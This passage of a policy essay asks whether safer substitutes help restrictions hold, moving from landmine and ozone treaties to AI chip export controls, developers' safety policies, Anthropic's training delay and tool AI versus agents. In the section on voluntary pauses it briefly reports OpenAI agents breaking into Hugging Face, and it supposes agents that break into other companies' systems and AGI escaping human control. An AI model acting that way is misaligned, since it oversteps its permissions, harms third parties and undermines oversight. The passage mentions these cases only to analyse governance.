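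Gas is also more useful to some governments than to others. Iraq used it extensively against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria's government kept using it after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Both found it useful against poorly protected people, so high explosives were apparently not a full substitute, and neither the norm against gas nor the risk of punishment deterred them.

### Landmines

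The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It leaves armies some alternatives, including mines designed for vehicles and charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. More than 160 countries joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons. Finland's government likewise said it wanted more options for dealing with a more dangerous Russia.

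In these explanations, the ministers referred to alternatives mainly by implication. They did not say that the permitted weapons had become worse or harder to get. Finland joined only in 2012, after planning to replace its mines with other weapons, so its withdrawal suggests that it no longer considered those weapons sufficient. In the inequality, V rose while s stayed roughly the same. Leaving as a group may also have lowered c, because no single country had to take all the criticism.

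Norway also borders Russia and has access to much the same weapons as Finland, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister argued that weakening the stigma against mines would make it easier for others to use them. Access to substitutes therefore can't alone explain why Finland left and Norway stayed.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who draw lessons for AI from the Montreal Protocol mostly want to copy its enforcement. One proposal is to penalize countries that stay outside an AI treaty or leave it, for example by restricting their access to members' markets. Another is to write measurable thresholds of AI capability into law, so that governments can act on a measure as definite as an ozone reading. The Stimson Center draws similar lessons for cyberspace, recommending binding commitments and regular reporting combined with incentives and penalties. AI also partly resembles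 the ozone case in its concentrated production, since only a few companies can train the most capable models.

The profitable alternative to CFCs has a much weaker parallel in AI. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1986, according to figures Dugoua cites, and the company expected to earn more from their replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI models, so a rule that stopped them from building stronger ones would threaten their main business unless they had something comparably profitable to sell. The usual suggestion is narrower AI systems.

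Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone precedent would transfer even to climate change. The cost of replacing CFCs was spread over many buyers, whereas the cost of cutting carbon emissions would fall heavily on particular industries, which would fight it. A limit on frontier AI resembles the climate case in this respect. Maxwell and Briscoe advised finding companies that would gain from a rule and recruiting them as allies. In AI, these might be companies that already have good safeguards and would benefit if the law required everyone to have them.

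Cutting off the supply of CFCs gradually ends their use because refrigerators leak and wear out. A published AI model, however, doesn't run out, and people can copy it for almost nothing, as Stability AI found with the first version of Stable Diffusion. An AI treaty would therefore have to take effect before the restricted model spread.

The landmine withdrawals show that a government that feels threatened may abandon a restriction even when the substitutes are as good as when it agreed to it. The same could happen to any AI limit with military consequences.

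Dugoua's findings suggest that a modest but binding rule could push companies to develop a substitute, but a government that restricted powerful general AI systems before one existed would be taking a larger gamble than governments took with the ozone treaty. Chemists in 1987 had a short list of molecules that they expected to work, and DuPont could estimate that it needed about five years. AI developers have no comparable list of safer systems that would provide most of the value of a more powerful general one.

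## Limits on frontier AI: chip exports, company commitments and narrower systems

Governments and developers have begun to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems, without waiting for a safer replacement. The US government controls exports of the chips that developers use to train these systems, and some developers have promised to hold back models they can't make safe enough. Researchers have also proposed narrower systems that would do much of the same work.

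### Chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from China's armed forces and weapons developers. The first rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second limit matters because developers split a training run across thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

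Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, below the limit of 600. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication between chips. V3 scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests, so the H800 evidently retained much of the H100's value, including what Washington wanted to deny China.

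In October 2023 the government dropped the test of link speed and scored chips on calculation alone:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,824. The rule also took account of the score per square millimetre, so that buyers could not combine many small chips instead. For a chip of the size Nvidia planned, the limit was 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

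| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 | Banned |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 | Halted in April 2025, allowed again that July |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4.8 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |

The H20 calculated only 15% as fast as the H100, but its memory was faster. Training a model depends heavily on calculating speed, while memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce answers. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training models but a good one in running them once trained.

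In April 2025 the government halted sales of the H20 too, then reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, which has no reduced features. Nvidia had previously designed chips to fit the rules, but the government wrote the new rule to fit a chip Nvidia already sold, setting the limit at 21,000, well above the H200's score.

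### What China can buy in late 2026

The U.S. government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the arrangement routed them through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

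Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. A Chinese company can therefore still apply for the chip through its supplier, but the Chinese government may block the import.

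Chinese companies could also rent controlled chips in other countries over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a licence because buyers there might pass the chips on, although data centres with American owners are exempt. The rule raises c in the first section's inequality by making an unrestricted rival harder to reach.

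### A substitute that keeps the harm as well as the value

A general answer about nerve agents can satisfy a toxicology student without helping a poisoner, because the two want different information. Chips can rarely be separated this way, because the computing power a Chinese developer wants for training better models is the same computing power that export controls are meant to limit. A permitted chip that keeps 90% of the value to the buyer probably keeps close to 90% of the danger that concerns the US government, so it is not a near-substitute, which by definition must be less harmful.

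The H200 calculates about 6.7 times as fast as the H20. To match the calculating speed of 10,000 H100s, a developer would need only 10,000 H200s, but about 67,000 H20s, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong can calculate as fast as about four million H20s.

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which will improve faster with more customers. They say Nvidia's sales keep those developers writing software for American chips and bring in revenue that pays for American research. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". On this view, allowing the sale of good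 chips preserves the restrictions on the very best ones by weakening China's motive to develop replacements.

Opponents of selling advanced chips to China want to deny its developers computing power to preserve the American lead. They can point to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. They can also point out that when the H200 became available, China's government restricted imports of it even though Chinese companies wanted the chip. A generous offer did not persuade Beijing to stay dependent on Nvidia, which suggests that the time for using sales to maintain that dependence has passed. This doesn't refute the case for selling, since Beijing might have been less determined if Washington had never imposed controls.

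It is hard to say how well the controls work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The smuggling continued even though China could legally buy an alternative, the H20, that year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The controls may have kept that gap from closing, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

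Some form of the restriction has now lasted four years under two presidents. The availability of permitted chips does not explain this well. Washington blocked sales of the H800 about seven months after Nvidia announced it, because it retained too much performance. The weaker H20 stayed on sale for more than a year before its first ban, but Nvidia kept lobbying for permission to sell something better. Two chips are too few to support a general rule, but they illustrate how a good substitute can alarm the government while a poor one leaves the seller and its customers dissatisfied.

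Nvidia may find the current limits tolerable simply because the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of its quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). CFCs were a similarly small part of DuPont's revenue when it backed the Montreal Protocol. But this comparison makes the limits look less costly to Nvidia than they are, because it would sell far more in China if both governments allowed it.

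Dugoua found that the ozone treaty led companies to develop less harmful chemicals. Chip controls instead give Chinese companies a reason to develop rival chips that aren't restricted. If they succeed, the American controls can remain in force while protecting less and less.

### Promises that depend on what competitors do

Developers' commitments face the same difficulty, because a company that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Several developers have written this concern into their safety policies. In 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, said the company might lower its requirements if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the total risk would be small in that case. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) says the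 company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI added a more specific clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

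In terms of the inequality, suppose a safeguard does a company 5 units of harm while its competitors have the same one, but 50 once they drop theirs and start to take its customers. Suppose abandoning the safeguard would do the company 15 units of harm through bad publicity and resignations. The company keeps the safeguard in the first case, because 5 is less than 15, and drops it in the second, because 50 is more. A company with a competitor clause announces this in advance, which is honest, but the clause also allows the least careful developer to release the others from their promises. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage by preventing its safeguards from falling all the way to a competitor's level.

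In its original policy, published in 2023, Anthropic had gone further, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed the difficulty of measuring risk, since its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the revised policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular risk reports. It will delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

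This revision is fairly good evidence for the near-substitute claim. A pause would have stopped Anthropic's business and given it nothing in return for the lost progress, and the company withdrew its promise to pause before ever using it. Another part of the same policy required strong protection against misuse for biological weapons. Anthropic could meet this requirement with classifiers, which let most of its business continue, and it has kept such classifiers from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to its current models.

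### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the second of two essays in which he argues for slower development. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

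Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, delaying some launches. It limited internal use of one model as well, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to research more capable successors.

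The release pause costs Anthropic more than the training delay because it leaves finished models unsold. The delay takes nothing away from current customers, who can still buy Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the delayed model would not have been ready to sell for some time anyway. During a release pause, customers also keep the existing models, so they lose only the improvement. If a new model would be worth 110 to a customer and the current one is worth 100 (invented figures), the customer keeps 91% of the value while waiting. Anthropic's risk is that customers switch to a competitor that offers a model worth 110 in the meantime.

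Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure. He described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also diverted dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

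ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. They had begun trading only 11 days earlier, after an offering that raised $81 billion. We can't confidently attribute the rise to the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise makes it hard to believe that shareholders expected a heavy loss.

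Some readers doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Another commenter argued that Anthropic was making other sacrifices besides delaying a model, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's original schedule to know whether the pause changed its plans.

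### How much time the delay buys

A six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development. Lifland (2026), who reports the forecast in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay. Research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. By this estimate, Anthropic loses one day of progress for every two to three weeks it waits.

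The forecast covers only the postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk considerably even if the model arrives almost as early as before. But a company can make such improvements without a delay, so this benefit depends on what extra work the delay leads it to do.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every generation. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the time AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

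In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might gain in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of his two essays.

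The older model is a very good near-substitute for the new one, so Anthropic gives up little enough by waiting 14 days to accept the delay. For the same reason, the wait slows research very little. The statistician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, was nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days seemed, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A longer wait would slow research more, but it would also widen the gap between the old and new models and increase the temptation to end the wait.

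Developers have paused before without a long-term policy. OpenAI stopped training its models for a time after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together.

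Anthropic has not offered to stop alone either. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, although he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The company has shown that it will accept setbacks like the six-week delay. Extending the delay in January would be a harder test if a competitor had just released a better model.

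### A customer with other suppliers

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a different kind of limit, one on what a customer may do with a model. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the department had a choice of suppliers. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

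The restricted version of Claude seems to have been an excellent substitute for an unrestricted one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. Measured by the military's uses of Claude at the time, s was close to 1. The Pentagon nevertheless ended the relationship and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

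OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and that law and military policy already contained these principles. If this is accurate, the Pentagon objected less to the limits themselves than to letting a supplier enforce them. The final say would then be most of what the government thought it was giving up, and a count of blocked missions would not measure that. Because other companies could supply similar models, the Pentagon stood to lose little by switching suppliers.

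Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer. It could afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth less than 2% of the $14 billion a year that the company said it was earning at the time. The supply chain risk designation threatened more of its business, because defence contractors might also have to drop Claude. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)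 describes.

This case counts against the near-substitute claim in two ways. The Pentagon did not accept the limits even though a substitute kept almost all of the value, and Anthropic maintained them without the Pentagon's agreement. Principle and reputation probably explain Anthropic's decision better than the substitute does. The restriction's practical effect is less certain, because the Pentagon can turn to suppliers that do not insist on enforcing such limits themselves.

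### Tools instead of agents

The proposals that best fit the near-substitute claim would change what developers build. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, argues in detail that narrow AI could substitute for AGI. The original LessWrong discussion also raised this idea.

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in all three could replace people and might escape human control. Tool AI is weak in at least one of these properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow, and a general assistant that acts only when asked has little autonomy. Aguirre argues that such tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including medical advances and higher productivity.

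He does not expect tools to win on their own merits. His plan would cap computing at 10²⁷ operations for training any model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one, about the output of 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken care. Makers of weaker or narrower systems would face lighter rules. The plan therefore combines a substitute with enforcement, much as the Montreal Protocol did.

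Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it or pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories that could account for the available data. The other answers questions by weighing the theories' predictions:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

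The sum covers all the theories, so the system doesn't have to commit to the most likely one. Suppose somebody asks whether an AI agent's planned action would cause serious harm. Under a theory with a 90% probability, the chance of harm is 0.1%, and under another with a 10% probability, it is 20%. The weighted answer is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the operator blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, the operator would block this one, but would have allowed it based on the most likely theory alone.

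Scientist AI could help researchers by proposing explanations and experiments, and it could also act as a guardrail on ordinary agents. As a guardrail, it could preserve much of the agents' value, because companies could still use them for most work and lose only the actions it blocks. This depends on Scientist AI estimating harm accurately, which is a large assumption for situations unlike any in its data.

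### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool must wait for a person to read its answer and decide what to do, while an agent can act at once. An agent can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power. A company that uses tools will therefore tend to lose to one that uses agents, and users will turn their tools into agents to keep up.

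How much slower a tool is than an agent depends on how often a person has to step in. If a task has 100 steps that each take an AI system 10 seconds, an agent working alone finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends five minutes reviewing every step, the task takes more than eight and a half hours, 31 times as long. If a person reviews only the five riskiest steps, it takes about 42 minutes. A rule that requires approval for a few important decisions might keep much of an agent's value, while a ban on all independent action would lose most of it in work like this.

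It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. One such program, AutoGPT, came out about two weeks after GPT-4 in 2023. This is one reason to doubt, as the LessWrong commenter does, that anyone could draw a clear line around the safe systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse a Scientist AI in this way, and say it would need both technical safeguards and rules on who may use it and how.

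Supporters of narrower systems have two good replies. First, some of an agent's advantage does not benefit the public. Aguirre argues that much of AGI's commercial appeal lies in replacing workers, so a society could give up AGI and still keep better medicine and science. Second, the comparison should include accidents. An agent that finishes in 17 minutes but sometimes breaks into another company's systems may be worth less than a slower tool once the harm to victims is counted. If the developer has to pay for that damage, the agent may be worth less to the developer too.

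Evidence from 2026 shows that the loss from a limit to tools would be greatest in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. It did not separate agents from simpler tools, but companies increasingly want AI that can carry out research with little supervision, and a limit to tools would rule that out.

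AlphaFold is the usual example of how much of an agent's value a narrow system can retain. Researchers around the world use it, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold solved one well-defined problem for which scientists had already collected decades of data, so it is weak evidence of how much value tools would retain across the economy. Scientist AI is still a research programme, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build it.

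The retained value also differs between the people who would benefit from the restriction and the companies that would have to accept it. A patient who wants a new medicine may not care whether a tool or an agent helped discover it, so s could be close to 1 for the patient. It could be far lower for a developer that expects agents to build its next model, and for that developer V includes its position relative to competitors.
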